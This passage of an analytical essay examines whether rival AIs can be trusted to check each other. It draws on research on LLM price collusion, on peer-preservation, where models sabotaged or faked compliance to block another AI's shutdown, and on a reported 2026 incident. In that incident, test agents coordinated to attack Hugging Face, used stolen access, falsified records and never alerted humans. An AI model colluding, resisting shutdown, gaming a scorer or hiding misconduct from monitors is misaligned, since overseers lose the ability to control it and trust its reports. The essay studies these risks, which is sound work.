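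The researchers also checked whether the methods had merely improved the test scores. The gains carried over to a benchmark that the AIs had not used, to audits with longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the AIs had worked on. Giving the AIs human ideas to start with did not improve the results.

These are the right kinds of check, and the results are good evidence that AIs can already do useful work on alignment. But the checks measure behavior, and a model that had learned to act honestly whenever it might be observed could also do well on a new benchmark or in a longer conversation. The study's title limits its claim to well-characterized failures, and people most need protection from failures that nobody yet knows how to measure.

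Yudkowsky argues that many problems will appear only once an AI is capable enough to be dangerous, such as when it first has a real chance of defeating its makers. On that view, a model 4.7 times larger is not a close enough substitute for a superintelligence. Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in weaker models before then, and can keep training an AI as its abilities gradually increase, so it never has to make one drastic leap. The disagreement affects how much a good result like Anthropic's is worth. If abilities rise gradually and researchers repeat the checks at each stage, each good result adds to the evidence. But a model might start to fake its answers at some stage, and later results could then look just as good without being evidence of anything.

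### Asking several AIs separately

People can also cross-check answers by putting the same question to several AIs separately and accepting an answer only if they all agree. One honest AI can block a false answer, because its answer will not match. If all the AIs are saboteurs, they have to choose the same lie without consulting one another for it to be accepted.

Suppose three saboteur AIs each choose one of 1,000 flaws. If they choose at random, all three match one time in a million, because the second and third each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching the first. But if one flaw is the obvious choice and each AI picks it with probability 0.9, all three pick it about 73% of the time (0.9³).

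The table shows how much a match should reassure people. It assumes that the three AIs are equally likely to be all honest or all saboteurs, and that honest AIs always agree.

| Chance that each saboteur picks the obvious flaw | Chance that all three saboteurs match | Chance that a matching answer is sabotaged |
|---|---|---|
| No flaw is obvious | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 42% |

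In the last row, the match has taught people very little, since they started with a 50% chance of sabotage.

People are quite good at making the same choice without talking. The economist Thomas Schelling asked Americans where and when they would try to meet someone in New York without having arranged a place or time, and many chose Grand Central Station at noon. AIs with similar training might do even better. The AIs' developers could make this harder by shuffling and renaming the parts in each AI's copy of the drawings, so that "the first valve" was a different valve for each AI. But if one valve could do far more damage than any other, each AI could still identify it from the physics.

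How well cross-checking works also depends on what people ask. A question like "Is this plant safe?" has only one false answer, so three saboteurs will always agree on it. Asking for the pressure at which each of 500 pipes would burst gives them many more ways to contradict each other, and engineers can burst a few pipes to see which AI was right. Cross-checking is less useful for the design itself, because three honest AIs would probably design three different plants. People would do better to pick one design and ask the other AIs detailed questions about it.

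Agreement on those details might not be enough. In a second version of Yudkowsky's staples-and-paperclips example, the design contains a new AI that will divide the gains between the designer and the checker. People could reduce the danger by asking for things that cannot run a program, such as a filter membrane, and by writing the plant's control software themselves.

### Too weak to matter, or too strong to trust

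The easiest way to get technology that people can check is to ask weaker AIs for simpler things. Yudkowsky accepts that such AIs are also less likely to collude, but questions what use they would be. He writes that a sponge is perfectly safe too, but building one does not stop a competitor from destroying the world six months later. He expects other developers to build stronger and more dangerous AIs within months, so he thinks a safe AI helps only if it can prevent this.

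As an example of the power he thinks would be needed, he describes destroying every GPU in the world, since developers use these chips to train AI. He does not recommend this, and calls it a mild overestimate of what would be necessary. An AI that could do it would have to be able to outwit or overpower a great many people, so its makers could not rely on it being too weak to harm them.

In *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, Drexler agrees that this is the key question and thinks it has a clear answer, at least in outline. He argues that systems Yudkowsky would call weak can still be excellent at limited tasks in engineering, planning and testing defenses against simulated attacks. People could use them to design and build defenses before stronger AIs exist. The defenders would move first, could gather as many physical resources as they needed, and could restrict what future attackers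 could get, so whatever the stronger AIs planned would have limited effect.

Some of these defenses are also among the easiest outputs to check. If AIs wrote secure software with proofs that a computer could verify, people could use it without trusting the AIs, and a later superintelligence would find it harder to break into other computers. Defenses against engineered diseases or new weapons would require slow experiments, as drugs and materials do. If dangerous AIs arrived six months after the first useful ones, people would have to use those defenses untested or go without them.

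Drexler's plan would also require cooperation from people outside the project. A company cannot restrict its rivals' resources by itself, and governments would probably resist one that tried. Christiano makes this objection to the drastic acts Yudkowsky discusses, and thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how strongly governments would respond. Drexler's plan is more defensive than those acts, but a rival country might not see the difference if the same AIs were both building physical defenses and planning how to withhold resources from adversaries.

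Christiano doesn't think any single act has to save the world. He expects AIs to become useful well before they become dangerously powerful, as they learn to suggest ideas, find problems with them and propose improvements. He thinks that by the time AIs can double the pace of AI research, they should also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. They could also convincingly demonstrate the danger and take up the opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise use to grow.

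The two releases of 2026 support the first part of this. AIs proved theorems and improved the training of other AIs while people could still examine the results and withdraw some of them. But Yudkowsky claims only that weak AIs can't do enough to stop the stronger ones, and more good mathematics would not refute that. Christiano himself accepts that such help does not remove the problem, because if humans can't solve alignment, there is no obvious reason to think that AIs will.

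Christiano is also describing what *aligned* AIs could do, whereas the proposal has to get the same help from unaligned ones, so people would have to check each contribution. If AIs doubled the number of ideas about alignment but people could check only as many as before, research might hardly speed up. Letting other AIs do most of the checking would remove this limit, but the proposal would then again depend heavily on those AIs not colluding.

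### One AI that thinks only about engineering

Yudkowsky would rather use a single AI that works only on nanotechnology and one application of it than several AIs that check each other. He would use partial insight into the AI's thinking to build an imperfect alarm that goes off if it starts to reason about any mind, human or artificial. He would also try to train it to accept correction.

If the alarm went off, he would shut down the whole line of research. He argues that stopping only that train of thought and continuing would be fatal, because eventually a forbidden one would escape detection. For example, if the alarm missed one forbidden train of thought in twenty and people carried on after every alarm, the chance that at least one of the first twenty had escaped detection would be about 64%.

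He still expects this plan to fail, but its advantage is that people have a simple rule for when to stop. In a group of AIs that audit each other, an alarm for reasoning about deception would go off constantly, because such reasoning is part of the job. But with only one AI, no other AI would report a bad valve. People would have to find faults in the technology by themselves, and this is where Christiano's optimism about checking is least convincing.

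A commenter on Drexler's post raised another problem, which is that the technology people need may be impossible to design without thinking about minds. Designing machines that work among people requires accounting for what people do, and designing a defense against hostile AIs requires anticipating how those AIs would attack. Yudkowsky's method might therefore work for a filter membrane, but not for most of what Drexler wants to build.

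### Nanotechnology as the test case

Nanotechnology is the example in much of this dispute. Yudkowsky and Drexler use the word to mean machines built with atomic precision. Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently capable AI could use nanotechnology to overpower humanity, and he also chose it as the task for his single AI. Drexler wrote some of the founding books on the subject, but several people discussing his post doubted that it was a good test of what AIs could do.

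One commenter had always thought of nanotechnology as a stand-in for whatever unknown technology a superintelligence might invent, and was surprised to see it in a specific plan. Yudkowsky answered that we basically know nanotechnology is possible, because living cells already contain molecular machines and physics allows much stronger ones. He compares the difference to that between birds and airplanes.

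Others accepted that it might be possible but doubted it could come quickly. One thought Yudkowsky was leaving out the many intermediate steps and the large amount of labor, probably by robots, that they would take. This commenter argued that even a superintelligence could not skip the research by reading scattered papers from different laboratories, because too many possible realities fit the same weak data. A commenter elsewhere recalled that Drexler's approach needed systems of about 10¹⁵ atoms with very few errors, but had been stuck since the 1990s at error rates above 80% per atom. At an 80% error rate, the chance of placing ten atoms correctly in a row is about one in ten million.

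Another commenter imagined a team of humans with a billion years to think, limited computing power and effectively no useful experiments. The commenter tentatively gave them perhaps a 40% chance of success, and thought a superintelligence might be more capable. But the commenter did not consider the question very important, because weaker AIs would have made humans obsolete before then. Christiano similarly expects that by the time any AI can overpower people with nanotechnology, other AIs will have transformed human research or killed people in more boring ways.

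If nanotechnology needs years of experiments, people can examine each stage and stop when something looks wrong. Christiano expects early AIs to do large projects in roughly this way, by learning smaller tasks with quick feedback and combining them in teams that include many humans at first. If an AI could instead go straight from published papers to a finished machine, people would have no earlier stages to examine before testing the machine itself.

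But the need for experiments would slow down defenders as well as attackers. Drexler's plan assumes that people could develop some extremely capable technologies quickly. If the commenters are right about the missing steps, an unaligned AI is less likely to surprise people with nanotechnology, but people are also less likely to have defenses based on it before stronger AIs arrive.

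## What AI systems have done when set against each other

The proposal also depends on how real AI systems behave, and researchers can already test some of this. They have made AI systems compete in simulated markets and repeated games, and tested whether one AI will protect another from shutdown. In July 2026, a large group of AI agents cooperated without permission during a test designed for another purpose. None of these cases involved superintelligences or AIs known to have opposing long-term goals, so each is evidence about only part of the proposal.

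### Collusion, failed coordination and conflict

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, divides the ways groups of AIs can fail into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, AIs with the same goal fail to achieve it together. In conflict, AIs with different goals fail to cooperate when they should. In collusion, AIs cooperate at the expense of people who needed them to compete.

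If the engineers never learn about a bad valve in A's desalination plant, B and C may have colluded to keep quiet. They may instead have miscoordinated, with both wanting the fault reported but each leaving it to the other. Or they may have been in conflict, and discredited each other's reports so often that the engineers stopped reading them. The remedies differ, because a larger reward for informing could break up collusion but make conflict worse.

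The distinction also matters when AIs fail to collude. They may prefer to compete, or they may be trying to cooperate and doing it badly. AIs will probably get better at coordinating as they become more capable, so poor coordination in today's systems offers little protection against collusion by later ones.

### Programs that learned to keep prices high

The longest line of experiments concerns programs that set prices. In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues had programs that learn by a method called Q-learning compete in a simulated market. Each program estimates how much profit each price will eventually bring in each situation. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, occasionally tries another, and corrects its estimates based on what it earns.

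Without being told to cooperate, the pricing programs learned, given enough time, to charge more than the competitive price (the price at which neither firm could earn more in that period by changing its own). They also punished price cuts with cuts of their own, which they gradually reversed over several periods. But the programs needed long and costly training, and competitors could easily exploit them, so it was unclear whether firms would ever use them.

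Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with language models, which need no extra training. Two firms sold similar products, and a separate agent based on GPT-4 set each firm's prices. In each of the 300 periods in a run, an agent saw its own recent sales and profits, both firms' recent prices, and the notes it had written in the previous period. Each agent was told to maximize long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation or of the competitor being an AI. The agents could affect each other only through their prices.

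The researchers made 21 runs with each of two sets of instructions. One set repeated that the agent should concentrate on profit, and the other pointed out that a firm usually sells more by charging less than its competitor. Prices rose above the competitive level with both sets. With the profit instructions, the firms together earned almost as much as a single owner of both could have. With the undercutting instructions, the average price was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92.

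The demand formula used in the experiment makes it possible to work out what an agent gains by undercutting its competitor.

| Prices | Firm 1's profit per period | Firm 2's profit per period |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.92 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| Firm 1 cuts its price to 1.66, firm 2 stays at 1.92 | about 41 | about 20 |
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |

Firm 1 gains about 7 in the period when it undercuts firm 2. If firm 2 then cuts its price and both end up charging 1.47, firm 1 earns over 11 less per period than it did before undercutting. One period of price war therefore more than cancels the gain, so two firms that expect retaliation can keep prices high without discussing it.

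Fish and colleagues found evidence that the agents reasoned in roughly this way. Of the 239 sentences in the agents' plans that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers returned to an early period of each run, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it set a price again. The new price was substantially higher. The agents also tended to follow the competitor's price up and down, and the effect lasted several periods.

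The pricing agents sustained cooperation only by watching each other's prices and expecting to meet again, which is evidence against relying on the AIs' inability to read each other's code. Two of Drexler's conditions, that AIs communicate very little and remember nothing after a task, would make such cooperation harder. A takeover plot also differs because it may happen only once, leaving no later chance to punish an informer.

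Economists call this behavior collusion because customers pay more. But the agents were doing what their owners had asked, and the owners profited. No agent gave up a reward to protect another, and nobody offered a reward for informing on the others, so the experiment does not show how AIs choose between a reward from humans and a share of the gains from a plot.

### Changing the sellers and the instructions

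Both agents in the main experiment used the same model and the same instructions, so they are poor stand-ins for rivals. In another test, Fish and colleagues gave one agent the instructions about profit and the other the instructions about undercutting. This weakened the collusion, but both agents still charged more than the competitive price. The agent with the undercutting instructions charged less and earned more than the other. The agent with the profit instructions charged less than it would have against an agent with the same instructions.

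Two agents based on the same model can share tendencies even when their instructions differ. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) studies markets in which the agents use different language models, which is closer to what the proposal requires.

Fish and colleagues also repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, using the instructions about profit. The average price was 1.79, and each firm's average profit was 27.2, well above the competitive figure of 22.3. The problem had persisted through two years of progress, but the results do not show that more capable models collude more, because GPT-4 had come closer to the monopoly profit with the same instructions. In separate work, the same researchers found the tendency to collude, to varying degrees, in Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini models.

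Instructions did not always have the effect that theory predicts. An agent that cares less about the future should fear a price war less, so the researchers told some agents that profit now is better than profit later. The average price barely changed, and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their plans. The researchers speculate that mentioning the future at all made the model "think" about it more.

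An auction experiment is more encouraging for supporters of the proposal. Two GPT-4 agents repeatedly bid for an item that both valued equally, so competition should have pushed their bids up to its full value. Their average profit was 11.5% of the item's value when the instructions mentioned that lower bids mean higher profits, but only 0.6% when they mentioned instead that higher bids win more auctions. Changing one remark almost restored competition, and the humans who set up a contest between AIs can choose the instructions. But there were only 12 runs of each kind, and these agents had no evident aims beyond the ones in their instructions. An unaligned AI might compete just as hard when told to, but stop once doing something else would serve its own aims better.

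Sellers can also collude by dividing up a market. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that language models did this when deciding how much of several goods to produce. AIs that inspect machine designs could do something similar by each ignoring certain kinds of fault.

Telling agents that they are being watched may do little to reduce collusion. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), researchers told agents in a market that humans would monitor their behavior, their reasoning or both. This generally reduced collusion, but only slightly. In one case, where the prompt encouraged collusion only implicitly, telling an agent that humans would monitor its reasoning made it collude significantly more, yet the AI that judged its written reasoning found it no more suspicious. People trying to select agents that do not collude by reading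 their reasoning would have missed the change.

Supporters would want to see a market that rewards agents for reporting collusion. Idowu and colleagues describe several ways to set one up. A competing agent could collect a bounty for flagging behavior that would be very unlikely in honest competition, such as bidders taking turns to win. Another agent could stay out of the market and earn rewards only for detecting hidden coordination. They think imperfect reports could be enough, because even a fair chance of detection can deter collusion. They report no results, but adding a bounty to the existing pricing experiments would be an inexpensive way to test whether language models inform on each other when rewarded for it.

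### Repeated prisoner's dilemmas

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a simpler test of the same behavior, and the payoffs for B and C show how much depends on whether the players will meet again. As before, joint silence is worth 3 to each, informing alone 5, and joint informing 1, but now in every round. Suppose both stay silent until one informs and then inform in every later round. If the chance of another round is always *d*, permanent silence is worth 3/(1 − *d*) to each. Informing at once is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Silence is at least as good when

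3 ≥ 5(1 − *d*) + *d*,

which means that *d* must be at least one-half. AIs that usually expect to meet again can therefore keep each other silent, while AIs that meet only once cannot do so by this method.

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh (2025) entered language models in a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas against 240 well-known strategies. The models did as well as the best of these, and sometimes better. They tended to cooperate at first, retaliate when an opponent defected, and then forgive. When an opponent changed its strategy mid-game, they adjusted within a few rounds.

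People usually welcome these habits in a partner, but the proposal needs AIs that inform on each other. An AI with these habits would start by staying silent and might forgive another that had informed. Retaliation is more useful to humans, because once one AI informed, the others could stop protecting it. However, the tournament measured only points, and a model that plays well for points may behave differently when its own goals are at stake.

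*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) also reports that models from different companies and generations differ in how willing they are to cooperate. This variation helps the proposal by giving makers a range of AIs to select from, though a group whose members are only slightly less cooperative than average might still collude. The variation also complicates Ruthenis's argument that good reasoners will converge, but present models are far from the superintelligences he had in mind.

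*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) tests how much cooperation depends on meeting the same opponent again by varying that and little else. Over 100 rounds, some models face the same opponent throughout, while others are told that their opponents change. The researchers call the choices "blue" and "yellow" so that the models are less likely to recognize the prisoner's dilemma. The prompt also tells the model to act as a human with limited ability to work out the best strategy, because the experiment is designed to study how well models imitate people. The same comparison without that instruction would bear more directly on Drexler's idea of erasing an AI's memory after each task.

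### Protecting another model from shutdown

In the games described so far, a model gained something by cooperating. Researchers at two University of California campuses call it *peer-preservation* when a model protects another AI without any such reward. Toback (2026) describes the set-up in *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That*. A fictional company called OpenBrain gives a model an ordinary task, such as decommissioning a server, that would lead to the shutdown of another AI. Nobody asks the model to protect the other AI, and it has information only about how the two have dealt with each other in the past.

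*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models tested, from six companies, sometimes disobeyed their instructions in order to protect another AI. They introduced deliberate errors, interfered with the shutdown or pretended to comply, and some tried to copy the other AI elsewhere. The rate of such behavior reached 99% in the most extreme case. The models also tried harder to preserve themselves when another AI was present.

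This behavior is relevant to whether an AI gains more by informing on other AIs than by staying silent, because an AI that protects others without reward might stay silent even when a takeover is unlikely. The behavior also appeared in models from competing companies, which casts doubt on the hope that separate training will make AIs indifferent to each other.

Supporters can point out that the models protected cooperative peers more than uncooperative ones. A history of rivalry would therefore probably weaken the effect. It would not remove the effect, because models also protected peers they recognized as uncooperative.

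How humans should respond depends on why the models protect each other. Fortune reports that the researchers consider several explanations. The models may be imitating the human instinct to protect others, which is common in their training text, or they may have a general aversion to causing harm or "something resembling AI solidarity". If the cause is aversion to harm, humans might get more reports by promising to pause or repair a saboteur instead of deleting it. But the promise would also reduce the penalty for joining a plot, so it would help with AIs that have this aversion and make things worse with AIs that care only about their own gain.

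The scenarios were fictional, and some models may have treated them as stories. They also tested whether a model would let another AI be shut down, not whether it would report a dangerous fault in that AI's work. An AI that refused to allow the shutdown could still be willing to report the fault, especially if humans rewarded it for doing so.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed outside account. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 records of what agents did and how they reasoned.

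OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program using a particular flaw, but the test's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40% of the targets. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages for each other. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

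The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI would score their test. METR used AI analysts to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives: 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping their peers. By then, the agents already had a way to produce the correct answers, but they believed the scorer would reject these answers because of how they had obtained them. As METR understands it, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting those answers.

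Many agents made some sacrifices to help each other. They shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances to get information for the group. METR did not notice any agents leaving the general work to others so they could concentrate on their own tasks, as self-interested agents might have done. Explicit trades were rare. One agent did much of the organizing and gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

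The agents also often coordinated badly. They overrode each other's work and made confident predictions that were wrong. One announced a risky step and went ahead after allowing about 40 seconds for objections. After another agent accidentally impersonated a colleague, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. A signature shows who sent a message, but it is much weaker than a logical commitment because it doesn't show what the sender will do. At least one agent acted on a signed message apparently without checking the signature. The group still achieved a great deal, so a plot can do damage without flawless coordination.

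### Copies or rivals?

METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a single internal OpenAI model and about 5% ran on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They were all trying to pass the same test, and one agent's success did not make the others worse off. They may also have learned to work together before the incident, since an OpenAI researcher told METR that training had rewarded cooperation between agents in some cases.

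The incident bears most directly on whether people can keep AIs apart, because OpenAI meant to isolate these agents and failed. It is much weaker evidence about whether rivals would collude, since nobody had set the agents against each other. Of Drexler's six conditions, the group clearly met the one about the number of AIs, and a single report to OpenAI could probably have stopped the attack. But the agents were alike, exchanged messages freely, often ran for days, and had read the research paper that describes their test.

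Defenders can therefore say that the incident shows what happens when builders ignore most of Drexler's advice. Critics can reply that OpenAI tried to follow his advice about communication, and that isolation is one of the easier conditions to check because checking it doesn't require knowing any AI's goals.

### Why nobody informed

Some agents objected to what the others were doing. One recognized the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but continued to use stolen access. A third asked the group whether to email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as manipulation of a real person. So agents could restrain each other on ethical grounds, but most objections changed little, and they reached only other agents.

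METR searched all the records for agents that considered alerting humans and found between three and six, less than 0.5% of the total, none of which did so. Almost none of the agents seem to have considered the question, so the forum post about METR's report that described a unanimous decision against informing is slightly misleading. The few that considered it thought reporting was not their task or saw no easy way to reach a human. Some agents took their concerns to the message board instead and treated the group as the proper authority.

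For supporters, these reasons are more hopeful than a firm preference for silence, because developers could make informing part of every agent's task, provide an obvious way to do it and offer a reward. OpenAI had apparently done none of this, so the incident does not test the proposal's payoffs. But the agents did not look for a way to report, and they kept quiet when they had little more than a test score to gain. An AI with a share of the universe at stake would have a much stronger reason to keep quiet, and a reward for informing can influence only an AI that considers informing.

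### AIs that reported on their own kind

METR's investigation also included something close to informing for a reward. The records were too long for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol search them, even though copies of this model had taken part in the attack. It found a lot of misconduct, including agents that had falsified parts of their own records. Copies of a model can therefore expose each other, at least when humans assign them the task and the plot is already over. This is some of the better evidence for the proposal, because the similarity between the AIs did not prevent the misconduct from being exposed.

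The reports were less reliable than a human expert's would have been. The analysts missed data, made up differences between datasets, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's software under an innocent description. The analyst did not clearly say that this was malicious and deceptive. METR asked another analyst to review the case, and that analyst suggested that the first had made the behavior sound *too* worrying, since the other agents had approved it.

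METR saw no specific sign that the analysts were lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed if they were. Its staff checked the reports by hand where they could, but the messages were hard to understand without a lot of context. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation and redacted some details, and METR could not question the internal model that had done most of the work.

The lenient report about the malicious change may have been a failure of judgment. Humans could hardly have told that apart from a small act of collusion, because the report would leave out the same fact in either case. A model from another company could check the records for such omissions, although the peer-preservation results suggest that it might be lenient too.
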